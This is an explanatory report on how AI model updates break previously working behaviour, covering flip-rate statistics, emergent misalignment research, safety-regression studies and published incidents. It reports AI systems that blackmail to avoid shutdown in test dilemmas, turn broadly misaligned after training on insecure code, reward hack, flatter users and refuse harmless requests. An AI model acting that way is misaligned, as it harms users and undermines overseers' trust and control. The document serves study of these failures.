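A developer usually writes a prompt by trial and error, keeping the wording that works best with the current model, so the prompt is fitted to that model's behavior. For example, a clinic may have added "Keep your questions to a minimum" because the old version asked patients too many. If a new version already asks fewer questions, the same instruction may stop it from asking any.

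Choosing the best prompt for the old model also makes a loss more likely when the model changes. Suppose the clinic tried three prompts on the old model, got scores of 80, 84 and 92, and chose the third. On the new model, the same prompts score 88, 90 and 89. The average rises from about 85 to 89, and the scores vary less with wording. But the clinic's own score falls from 92 to 89, because some of the third prompt's advantage was specific to the old model. Switching to the second prompt would recover one of the three lost points.

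Direct evidence for this mechanism is much thinner than for forgetting. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) comes closest. It trained small Llama models on several wordings of the same tasks and compared the gradients. In a 1-billion-weight model, the gradients for different wordings had an average similarity of 0.543, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. About a fifth of the combined gradient cancelled out. Training on one wording of a request therefore carries over only partly to another, and a provider's improvements may not fully reach an application whose prompt is unlike anything in the training. The experiment did not compare successive versions of a model, so it doesn't show how often developers' prompts stop working well after an update.

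### Bad training that spreads

In the cases so far, a model got worse at something because it was trained toward a different goal. Training can also produce a bad behavior that then appears in unrelated areas. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) call this emergent misalignment in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security hole. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time in tests. It also began to produce statements that AI should enslave humans, and a suggestion that a user who was tired of her husband hire a hitman. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none before the training. For GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%.

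In control experiments, training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class about security. Because the code was identical in this last case, the researchers suggest that the effect depends on the intent the answers seem to express. A model that learns to insert security holes without telling the user may be learning to act like an assistant that harms people.

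*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* offers another part of the explanation. A model can learn to misbehave only on the narrow task, but misbehaving everywhere is a more stable and efficient solution. Experts the researchers surveyed in advance failed to predict the result. That is worrying for anyone deciding which tests to rerun after an update, because the experts would presumably not have chosen the right ones.

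Betley and colleagues found that GPT-4o gave misaligned answers more often when they told it to answer as Python code or in JSON, a structured format that other programs can read. Both formats are closer to the training examples than ordinary prose is. Many applications ask for JSON because their own code has to process the reply, so a provider that tested such a model only in conversation would underestimate how often those applications get misaligned answers.

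Follow-up studies in 2026 have made the effect look less universal. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o. Only 2 of 12 open models showed it in both training runs, and those two each had more than 200 billion weights. Schreiber and Goldstein also point out that the original 20% came from eight questions chosen because the answers were interesting. The rate was 6% on 48 questions that the original team had fixed in advance.

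Researchers disagree about whether stopping training early helps. Betley and colleagues found that a Qwen model with 32 billion weights was still improving at the coding task after misalignment had begun to appear, and concluded that early stopping was unlikely to be a simple fix. Schreiber and Goldstein saved their models every few steps and found that most had nearly mastered the task before they became misaligned. In five of the seven runs where the model became misaligned, stopping in time would have avoided this and kept at least 90% of the new skill. The studies used different models and tests of misalignment, which may be why their findings differ.

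In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested how fine-tuning on 13 harmful datasets affected eight open models. They measured eight kinds of misbehaviour separately, excluding questions from the same field as the training data. Their score is the rise in the rate of misbehaviour as a share of the largest possible rise, so a model that goes from 20% to 60% scores 0.5. Average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Ministral also lost nearly 7 points on ordinary tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may have been mistakes. Qwen's low score may reflect its unusual architecture, much of which the fine-tuning method did not reach.

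They found no clear link with size, but their largest model had 70 billion weights, well below the size at which Schreiber and Goldstein found the effect consistently. More important for testing, a low overall rate could hide a large change in one kind of behaviour. After fine-tuning on insecure code, the average rate across the models was zero on the eight original questions, but discrimination clearly rose, which would matter to a company that uses a model to screen job applications.

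*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) shows that these experiments can mislead. Training a misaligned model on a few good examples seemed to correct it almost at once, but most of this effect came from the length of the answers in the training data. When the researchers evened out the lengths, the effect largely disappeared.

A provider that would never knowingly train its main model on sabotaged code could still cause emergent misalignment by accident. Domingues and colleagues cite earlier studies in which it came from reward hacking, where a model learns to get high scores by cheating. A provider could teach this with a reward that is easier to cheat than it looks. Researchers in several laboratories have now found emergent misalignment in many models, but how likely it is in a normal update is much less certain.

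### Good training that spreads

The same tendency to generalise can help the provider. Kutasov and colleagues wanted to stop Claude from taking harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 took such actions in 22% of cases, averaged over three tests. Training it on about 10,000 very similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well reduced the rate only to 15%. Using answers that also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well reduced it to 3%, and using nearly three times as much of this data reduced it to about 1%.

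They then trained the model on conversations in which a user faced a dilemma and asked for advice. The model had no tools and faced no dilemma itself. This training also brought the rate down to about 1%, with one twenty-eighth as much data as the largest set of dilemmas, and the model did better on a separate, broader assessment of its behaviour. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's principles, the rate was 19%.

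Training on dilemmas similar to the test brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero, but the model still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. A good score on a known test may therefore mean that the provider has fixed the behaviour everywhere, or only in situations similar to the test. This evidence comes from Anthropic's own models and methods, but it fits the results of Zhu, Jin and colleagues, whose RL training on one subject improved performance on several others.

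### Why a change does not stay in one place

Programmers normally limit side effects by dividing software into modules. A bank's website may have one module that calculates interest and another that prints addresses. Each has an interface that specifies its inputs and outputs. A programmer who rewrites the interest module can look up which other modules call it and test those, but doesn't need to retest the address module, which does not use it. This separation is never perfect, as Anthropic's hidden compiler bug showed, but it lets engineers make a reasonable list of what a change could affect.

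Machine learning lacks this separation. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google stated the principle that changing anything changes everything. They were writing about systems much narrower than today's foundation models. Suppose a model predicts whether a customer will repay a loan from income, age and address. If the bank starts to measure income differently and retrains the model, the weights on age and address will shift too, because training fits all the weights together. Changing the training settings or the choice of data has the same effect.

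The same principle applies across a foundation model's tasks and customers, since they all depend on the same weights. Nobody can look up which weights the complaint sorter uses, because every reply involves a large part of the network.

"Everything" is too strong as a description of what happens. In the experiments by Zhu, Jin and colleagues, SFT changed 93% of the weights by more than one part in 100,000 on the scale of the weights, but RL changed only about 20% of them by that much. Shenfeld and colleagues think the RL figure is low partly because the usual number format rounds very small changes away. When they used a more precise format, no weights were left unchanged, and the model performed the same. Either way, most behaviour survived. The principle is better read as a limit on what engineers can rule out. After a change to the weights, they cannot show from the system's design alone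 that a task is unaffected, so they have to test it.

### Lost ability or changed default

When the intake assistant stops asking about head injuries, the clinic needs to know whether the model can no longer ask or just doesn't ask without being told to. A capability is something the model can do under some reasonable prompt, while a default is what it does when the prompt leaves the matter open. The update in the running example changed a default, so the assistant will probably ask again if the clinic adds "Always ask about recent falls and blows to the head before writing the summary" to the prompt. If an update had made the model worse at understanding Somali, a new instruction would be unlikely to help.

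Researchers disagree about how much apparent forgetting is real loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes catastrophic forgetting as new training overwriting the weights that held the old skill, so that only retraining can restore it. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that the skill can survive. In one study, a carefully chosen prompt recovered abilities that a model seemed to have forgotten, which suggests that the model had inferred the wrong task. In other studies, a little retraining restored such abilities.

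Fine-tuning can change a model's default behavior so much that it seems to have lost an ability. After Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a base Qwen model on code, it answered every question with code, including questions about its wishes and opinions. Anyone testing it with ordinary questions might have concluded that it could no longer hold a conversation. But when the researchers placed the same questions inside a web application, the model gave answers they could assess.

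The clinic can use the same approach by trying several clearly different prompts on the cases that went wrong and checking whether any of them restores the old result. If one does, the problem was the model's default behavior or how well the prompt suited the model. If none does, the ability may be gone, or the clinic may not have found the right prompt. The clinic should also rerun the cases that still worked, since a firmer instruction to ask questions might make the assistant ask needless ones when a patient only wants to renew a prescription.

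A changed default is usually easier to repair than a lost ability, but it is just as dangerous until somebody notices it, because the patient with the headache ends up in the routine queue either way. If the provider leaves the new default in place, each of the fifty clinics has to discover the missing question and rewrite its own prompt, even though a single update caused the fault in all of them.

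## How often does an update break answers that were right before?

Most of the updates described below turned between 2% and 13% of all test answers from right to wrong, and a few broke a far larger share. Several of the updates still raised the average score. Nearly all of these figures come from tasks with one correct answer. Researchers have measured changes in safety behaviour far less often.

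### Losses hidden by a higher score

Suppose the bank keeps 1,000 old complaints, and its staff have confirmed the correct department for each one. The old version of the model sorts 800 of them correctly, and the new version sorts 840.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 740 | 60 |
| Old version wrong | 100 | 100 |

The 60 letters that only the old version sorted correctly are negative flips. The score still rises by 4 points, because there are 100 gains to set against them. Researchers express the losses as one of two rates:

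- as a share of all items, 60/1,000 = 6%
- as a share of the items the old version got right, 60/800 = 7.5%

The first rate is the share of all the bank's letters that the update newly missorts, while the second counts only letters the old version sorted correctly. The rates differ most when the old version was weak. If it had sorted only 200 letters correctly, 60 losses would still be 6% of all letters but 30% of those it had sorted correctly.

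The negative flip rate comes from image recognition, where *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) defined it as a share of all items. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (Xie, Lai and colleagues, 2021) applied it to language models. Sheng and Lu use the same name for the share of previously correct items that become wrong. *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* (Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) reports the share of previously correct items that stay correct, which would be 92.5% for the bank. Anyone comparing two studies therefore has to check which denominator each one used.

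The bank could not have worked out the 60 losses from the two scores, because any number of the new version's 160 mistakes, from none to all, could be on letters that the old version sorted correctly. If the two versions' mistakes were unrelated, the bank would expect to lose about 128 letters (16% of 800). Yan and colleagues divide the actual losses by this expected number to compare tests of different difficulty. For the bank the result is 60/128, or 0.47, so the two versions tend to missort the same letters.

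An old mistake can be less disruptive than a new one, because people and software adapt to it. Suppose both versions missort letters about mortgage fraud. The old version always sent them to Mortgages, where the staff had learned to forward them, but the new version sends them to Cards, where the staff haven't. Neither rate counts this as a loss. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes a wider measure that also counts items where the new version replaces one wrong answer with another.

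### Flips from retraining alone

Retraining a model changes some of its answers even if the developer isn't trying to improve it. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random starting weights. Both scored 78.3%, but they disagreed on 10.4% of the test images. If half of those disagreements were right answers becoming wrong and half were the reverse, replacing one copy with the other would break 5.2% of all answers without changing the score.

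Xie and colleagues found the same in BERT, an early language model from Google. They retrained it on four text-classification tasks and changed only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. Between 2.3% and 4.2% of all items went from right to wrong. Moving to a larger BERT raised accuracy on one of the tasks by 0.35 points but broke 2.82% of the answers, eight times the net gain. Srivastava and colleagues saw losses even in a very simple model that predicts credit risk. Retraining it on the same data broke an average of 5.5% of the answers that had been right.

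A loss of a few per cent is therefore weak evidence that a provider has made a model worse at any particular task, though it still matters to a customer whose letter goes to the wrong department.

### Telling a real change from luck

Language models usually pick their tokens partly at random, so a model may get a question right on Monday and wrong on Tuesday without any update in between. A test that asks each question once will count some of this random variation as flips. To address this, Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked each question ten times and used the reliable change index, a statistic from clinical psychology for judging whether a patient's score has changed by more than the questionnaire's measurement error.

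For each question, let p be the share of the ten answers that are correct. The index is

RCI = (p_new − p_old) / S_diff

where S_diff is the typical size of a difference produced by measurement error alone. It combines the errors of the two versions:

S_diff = √(SEM_old² + SEM_new²), with SEM = SD × √(1 − r)

SD is the standard deviation of p across all questions, and r is the reliability, which measures how well one random half of the answers agrees with the other. An index below −1.96 means the model got reliably worse at the question, and an index above 1.96 means it got reliably better. Measurement error alone would put about 5% of questions outside these limits.

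For the Llama models in the study, S_diff was 0.085. A question that went from nine correct answers to eight has an index of −1.2, which is within the margin of error. One that went from nine to six has an index of −3.5 and counts as reliably worse.

Cacioli tested two updates of small open models on 2,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, 500 each in physics, law, psychology and economics. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice exam with ten options per question.

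| | Llama 3 to 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 37.0% to 38.6% | 44.9% to 47.7% |
| Questions reliably better | 11.0% | 15.3% |
| Questions reliably worse | 10.3% | 12.7% |
| Median change among these, in correct answers out of ten | 5 | 9 |
| Subject with more losses than gains | Physics | Law |

The average gains of 1.6 and 2.8 points were the net result of much larger gains and losses. In the Qwen pair, the typical changed question went from almost always right to almost always wrong, or the reverse. A law firm that switched to Qwen 3 for its higher average would have got a model that was worse at law questions.

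Some of this movement is to be expected in any repeated test, because a question that the old version nearly always got right has little room to improve. In the main Llama analysis, the new version did reliably worse on 105 of the 187 such questions and reliably better on none. On questions that the old version nearly always got wrong, any change was an improvement. But this effect should be about the same in every subject, so it does not explain why one model family got worse at physics and the other at law.

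Cacioli also compared the Llama results with a conventional test that asks each question once and always takes the most probable token. The conventional test missed 42% of the questions that had reliably changed, and 25% of the changes it reported were within the measurement error. Cacioli estimates that three answers per question would be enough for a reliability of 0.90, so the clinic or the bank could avoid much of this error by running three times as many queries.

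The study was limited to models with 7 or 8 billion weights, and it ran Qwen 3 with its reasoning mode off. Cacioli left 52% of the questions out of the main Llama analysis and 67% out of the Qwen one, because the models' answers to them were always right or always wrong. The percentages in the table are shares of all 2,000 questions, including those left out. Of the remaining questions, Llama got reliably worse at 28% and Qwen at 39%.

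The number of losses is also less certain than the percentages suggest. Cacioli shuffled the labels "old" and "new" 1,000 times and counted how many answers seemed to get worse by chance. For Qwen, 95% of the shuffles produced 299 or fewer losses, so chance could explain the real count of 254. For Llama, the real count of 270 exceeded the equivalent chance level of 229. But 270 is 13.5% of the questions, and the paper elsewhere reports 10.3%, which is 206. That count would be below 229, although the chance level might also fall if calculated the same way.

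Sheng and Lu tested open models, asking each question once, and their results suggest that updates commonly break right answers in programming too. Average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 points in the five updates they focused on. But on one set of programming problems, of which the old versions had solved between 43 and 125, each update broke 10 to 17 of the right answers. That is at least 8% in every case, though the numbers are too small for precise rates.

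### The same prompt on a new version

Multiple-choice exams are a poor guide to applications like the bank's sorter, which depends on a tuned prompt. Relevance judges are a closer match. These are models that grade how well a passage answers a search query, and search engine developers use them in place of human graders. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) kept the judges' prompts fixed and changed only the model, using successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama. They compared the models' grades, from 0 to 3, with those of human graders on two public collections of queries from 2019 and 2020.

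The models graded passages using two prompts, UMBRELA and EXAM. With UMBRELA, the model is given the criteria and grades the passage directly. With EXAM, it rates how well the passage answers each question in a list about the topic, and the ratings are then converted into a grade. The oldest model in each family wrote the questions, so that differences between versions came only from the grading.

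Two developers who switched from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini for the same job could have seen opposite results, depending on which of the two prompts they used. On the 2019 collection, exact agreement with the human graders fell from 55.80% to 35.63% with the UMBRELA prompt but rose from 38.95% to 45.06% with the EXAM prompt.

Yu and colleagues also count regressions, which they define as grades that the older version got exactly right and the newer one did not. They describe the rate for GPT-5 mini under UMBRELA, 28.0%, as a share of the older version's correct grades. That cannot be right, because the fall in agreement alone means that the newer version got more than a third of those grades wrong. The rates are consistent with the fall in agreement if they are shares of all grades. The last column of the table converts them into approximate shares of the grades the older version got right.

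| Update and prompt | Exact agreement, 2019 | Lost, share of all grades | Lost, share of once-right grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini, UMBRELA | 55.8% to 35.6% | 28.0% | 48% |
| GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini, EXAM | 39.0% to 45.1% | 11.5% | 25% |
| Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, UMBRELA | 58.1% to 42.8% | 22.6% | 38% |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, UMBRELA | 23.0% to 35.9% | 6.7% | 29% |
| Gemini 3.1 to 3.5 Flash Lite, UMBRELA | 46.8% to 54.1% | 5.7% | 11% |
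| Gemini 3.7 to 3.8 Flash, UMBRELA | 45.0% to 46.7% | 2.3% | 5% |

The rates of loss cover both collections, while the agreement figures are for 2019 only.

Even where agreement improved, the new versions got wrong between 5% and 29% of the grades that the old versions had got right. The smallest loss came from an update between two Gemini models of the same generation, released close together. If that pattern holds elsewhere, it is a reason to adopt each small release instead of jumping a generation.

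GPT-5 mini probably did not become much worse at recognising a relevant passage. The correlation between its UMBRELA grades and human grades, a measure of how closely the two rise and fall together, fell only from 0.609 to 0.557. The model seems to have kept roughly the same ranking of passages but moved the boundaries between grades. The output of an application that only ranks results might hardly change, but one that shows every passage graded 2 or higher could change a lot.

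The EXAM prompt made small updates riskier. Going from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash broke 4.8% of all grades under UMBRELA and 11.5% under EXAM. To find out why, Yu and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash classify the regressions in the Gemini Flash family, and they checked 50 of the classifications by hand. In 18.3% of the EXAM cases, the new version reasoned soundly about the passage but then gave a grade that contradicted that reasoning. More steps may give a small change more chances to affect the result.

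Yu and colleagues ran most of the models only once. They repeated the Gemini Flash tests three times and found that average agreement hardly varied, but individual grades can change between runs even when the average is steady. Such changes might account for part of a 2.3% loss, but a 28.0% loss is far too large to be explained by them.

### The dispute over GPT-4

In the best-known study of changes between versions, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which are now long out of date. In the first version of the paper, they asked the models whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. The result spread well beyond the research community through reports such as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

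All 500 numbers were prime, so a model could have scored 100% by answering yes every time. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed this out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* and tested the models on 500 composite numbers. The March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime", and the June version almost always guessed "composite". Neither usually checked for divisors, even when it listed the ones to try. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the model's behaviour had changed, but that the original study gave no evidence that it had lost an ability.

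Chen, Zaharia and Zou then revised the paper and added 500 composite numbers. On the mixed set, GPT-4's accuracy still fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The June version of GPT-4 called nearly 99% of the numbers composite, which gives a score of about 50% even if the model can't tell primes from composites. But the March version's score of 84.0% is evidence against the claim that it was also only guessing.

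The choice of composite numbers probably explains the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a factor below 30, to rule out shortcuts. Chen, Zaharia and Zou drew theirs at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, a range in which about 95% of composite numbers have a factor below 30. A model that labels a number composite when it is even or ends in 5 would do well on the second set but could still do no better than chance on the first.

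The revised paper also shows that the update changed how GPT-4 responded to the prompt's instruction to think step by step. The March version followed the instruction and wrote 638 characters on average, while the June version wrote about four, which is just the answer. Without the instruction, even the March version scored only 59.6%, so most of its advantage over the June version came from following it.

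A similar change affected the code test, which used 50 easy programming problems. The share of GPT-4's unedited answers that ran and passed the tests fell from 52% to 10%, because the June version had begun to put formatting marks around its code, although the prompt asked for code only. When the researchers removed the marks, the score instead rose from 52% to 70%. Whether the software firm's coding tool got better or much worse would therefore have depended on whether the firm's own program removed the marks.

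On questions from a US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed, so between 4.2% and 8.2% of all answers must have gone from right to wrong. The researchers did not run this exam several times, so some of those changes may be due to chance. They did repeat an opinion survey with GPT-3.5, and running the same snapshot twice changed 3% to 7% of its answers, while moving from the March snapshot to the June one changed 27%.

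Many users believed that OpenAI was secretly making GPT-4 worse to save money. The study could not have shown this, because it compared two dated snapshots that developers could choose between. Willison (2023), a software developer, thought it more likely that users were noticing more flaws as the novelty wore off. He did complain that OpenAI published no release notes to tell developers what had changed.

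### Refusals and resistance to misuse

An update can make safety behaviour worse by causing the model to help with harmful requests that it used to refuse, or to refuse harmless requests that it used to answer. Such a refusal can be dangerous, for example when a patient tells the clinic's assistant that she has taken too many painkillers and the model now refuses to discuss overdoses.

There is little evidence on this, and the results are mixed. Most of it compares whole generations of models, and most of it reports only an overall rate for each version. In the 2023 study, GPT-4 answered 21% of 100 sensitive questions in March and 5% in June. When a well-known jailbreak was added to the questions, its rate fell from 78% to 31%. GPT-3.5's rate on the plain questions rose from 2% to 8%, and the jailbreak worked almost every time on both its March and June versions.

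In the largest recent comparison, *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), Ford, Van Doren and Dix gave four models, and later their successors, the same 726 hostile prompts, half of which included an image. Human annotators rated the harm in each reply. The attack success rate rose from 19% for GPT-4o to 27% for GPT-5, and from 9% for Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 19% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It fell from 62% to 55% between two of Mistral's Pixtral models, and from 39% to 34% between two Qwen models. The newer GPT and Claude models also refused outright much less often than their predecessors.

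The sizes of these changes are uncertain. Seventeen people rated the first set of replies and twelve rated the second, so stricter raters could account for part of the rise. The paper also gives two sets of figures for the older models. It lists GPT-4o's success rate on text alone as 30% in one place and 4.3% in another. GPT-5's rate was 26%, so it was either slightly safer than GPT-4o on text or far less safe, depending on which figure is correct.

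Other comparisons also show uneven progress. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) reports that attacks on Google's open Gemma models succeeded more often against Gemma 3 than against Gemma 2 or Gemma 4, though with only three runs per model. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that newer models were generally safer at controlling a simulated health-care robot, but that Gemini and Qwen improved less steadily than GPT and Claude. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) provides some evidence of stability, as it found larger differences between model families than between versions within a family. For instance, the rate of needless refusals rose only from 6.6% to 8.6% between Llama 2 and Llama 3.1.

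Whether a change counts as a regression can depend on the tester's rules. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) tested models on ordinary tasks involving harmful material. GPT-5.2 gave harmful replies 35.5% of the time, compared with 21.7% for the older GPT-4 Turbo. But the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) traces a low score for hateful content to requests to translate hateful text, which OpenAI's policies allow. OpenAI may likewise intend its models to give some of the replies that the paper counted as failures.

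Providers have the best data and publish some of it. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 is on par with GPT-5.4 Thinking on its disallowed content tests, and that most of the declines are not statistically significant. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* model card lists safety results as changes from the previous version and marks regressions in colour. *Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Raises Safety Concerns in AI Testing* reported that an earlier release did worse on Google's own tests, by 4.1% on text and 9.6% on images.

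In the system card for GPT-5.1, OpenAI said it built its tests around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well. Such tests are good for showing what an update fixed but less suited to finding what it broke, because a negative flip can happen only where the older model behaved well. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI added a test that used conversations typical of recent traffic, which should include many more cases that the older model handled well.

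Overall rates can hide flips in safety, as they do in accuracy. If the share of attacks that succeed falls from 10% to 8%, the new version may, per 100 attacks, block 2 that used to succeed, or it may block 7 that used to succeed and let through 5 that used to fail. The second possibility would worry a developer who had tested the old version against particular attacks and built an application around the results. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) counts such losses of resistance in classifiers, which are simpler systems, as "robustness negative flips". Until someone publishes the same count for successive versions of a commercial language model, there is no good estimate of how often an update turns a safe answer into an unsafe one.

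## What did release tests miss in three documented cases?

OpenAI and Anthropic have published detailed accounts of three episodes in which updates got through the release process and made a product worse. In April 2025, OpenAI changed the weights of GPT-4o. In August 2025, Anthropic changed the software that serves its Claude models. In March and April 2026, it changed the settings and instructions in Claude Code.

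### GPT-4o becomes a flatterer

When OpenAI updates the model in ChatGPT, it tests many small training changes one at a time, then combines the promising ones and tests the result. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update combined changes to how the model used feedback, memory (details from a user's past chats) and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies.

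Each change had looked good by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users also tend to give a thumbs-up to responses that agree with them. Besides flattering users, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report retraining the model without each change in turn, so it is unclear how much the thumbs ratings contributed.

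OpenAI had tested the update in four ways. It generally did well on offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of questions on subjects such as maths, coding and personality. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly dealt with malicious users. In an A/B test, a small number of users got the new version, and their ratings and usage suggested they liked it. Experienced staff talked to the model at length. Some thought its behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and its researchers were studying emotional reliance on the model, but no release test measured either.

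OpenAI released the update because the trial users liked it. In a post that shares OpenAI's title, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the developer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was giving the automated tests and the A/B test more weight than the staff's concerns. That is easier to see in hindsight. OpenAI did not report how often its testers had felt the same unease about updates that turned out well. If they felt it about most updates, blocking every update that made them uneasy would have stopped many good ones.

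The more basic problem with the A/B test was that thumbs ratings were part of both the new reward and OpenAI's evaluation of the trial. If people like flattery, a model trained to please them will do well in such a trial, and testing it on ten times as many users would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal monitoring had made the problem clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable. OpenAI has not said what share of users got the flattering version. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, but some of them would have been using other models.

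### Three faults in the software that serves Claude

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic sold access to Claude directly and through Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI. It was preparing servers for a version of Claude Sonnet 4 that could read up to a million tokens at once. From 5 August, a routing error sent 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to these servers, which gave worse replies. On 29 August, Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread requests across its servers, which increased the number of misrouted requests. The share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

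About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message misrouted. Even if only 0.8% of requests are misrouted at random, someone who sends 50 has a one-in-three chance of at least one bad reply. But the routing was "sticky", meaning that follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first, so some users got bad replies repeatedly. If the clinic's assistant had run on Sonnet 4, a patient whose first message went to the wrong server would probably have had most of her conversation there.

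On 25 August, Anthropic introduced a faulty configuration on its servers that use Google's TPU chips. It caused the models to occasionally give a high probability to a token that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain a Thai greeting, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic reversed the change.

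The third fault was the compiler bug that an earlier workaround had hidden. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and switching on debugging tools could change the result. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Claude Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change there on 4 September. In response to user complaints, it did the same for Opus 3 on 12 September. It could not reproduce the bug in Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there too as a precaution. Anthropic also replaced the fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens with an exact one, which made the service slightly less efficient.

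Exposure depended heavily on where a customer bought the model. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI, and the other two faults affected neither platform. So two clinics using the same pinned snapshot could have had very different experiences that August if one bought it from Anthropic and the other from Google.

Anthropic normally checks such changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and a trial on a small "canary" group. Its evaluations did not show the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic also said it had relied too much on noisy tests.

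Noise can hide a fault like the misrouting. Suppose the model answers 80% of test questions correctly on the right servers and 60% on the wrong ones. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, the average score falls by only 0.16 points. With 1,000 questions before the change and 1,000 after it, the difference between the two scores has a standard error (the typical size of its random variation) of about 1.8 points. Each test would need about half a million questions for the fall to be twice the standard error. At 16% misrouting, the score falls by 3.2 points, which the smaller test might just detect. This assumes that the test questions pass through the same routing as customers' requests. If engineers send them straight to the right server, they will miss the fault however many questions they use.

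Users began to complain in early August, but at first Anthropic could not distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August as the complaints became more frequent. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect the increase with a routine change made that day. Anthropic's privacy rules also restrict engineers' access to conversations, especially ones that users have not reported, which made examples of the problem harder to find.

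### Three changes to Claude Code

Claude Code lets users choose how much reasoning the model does. On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium because the model sometimes reasoned for so long at the high setting that the screen seemed frozen. Its tests had detected slightly worse results on most tasks and much shorter waits at medium, a tradeoff Anthropic later decided was wrong. The product explained the change and let users switch back, but most kept the new default. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April, after many users complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent.

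In the next change, on 26 March, Anthropic meant to delete Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away. This reasoning normally stays in the conversation so that Claude can refer back to its reasons for an edit. Because of a bug, the software deleted old reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude became forgetful, repeated itself and made odd tool choices. The deletions also stopped the service from reusing stored copies of the conversation, and Anthropic thinks this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

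This bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning hid it in most sessions on staff computers. Engineers took over a week to find the cause, and fixed it on 10 April. When they later ran Anthropic's automated reviewer on the faulty code, it found the bug using Opus 4.7 with access to the related code, but missed it using Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 came out on 16 April, six days after the fix.

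Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, so Anthropic released it with a new instruction in Claude Code's prompt. The instruction limited the model to 25 words between tool uses and 100 words in its final answer unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing had shown no regression. While investigating the complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests and removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One test showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April. A single bad result out of many could be chance, but this is less likely because the drop appeared in both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

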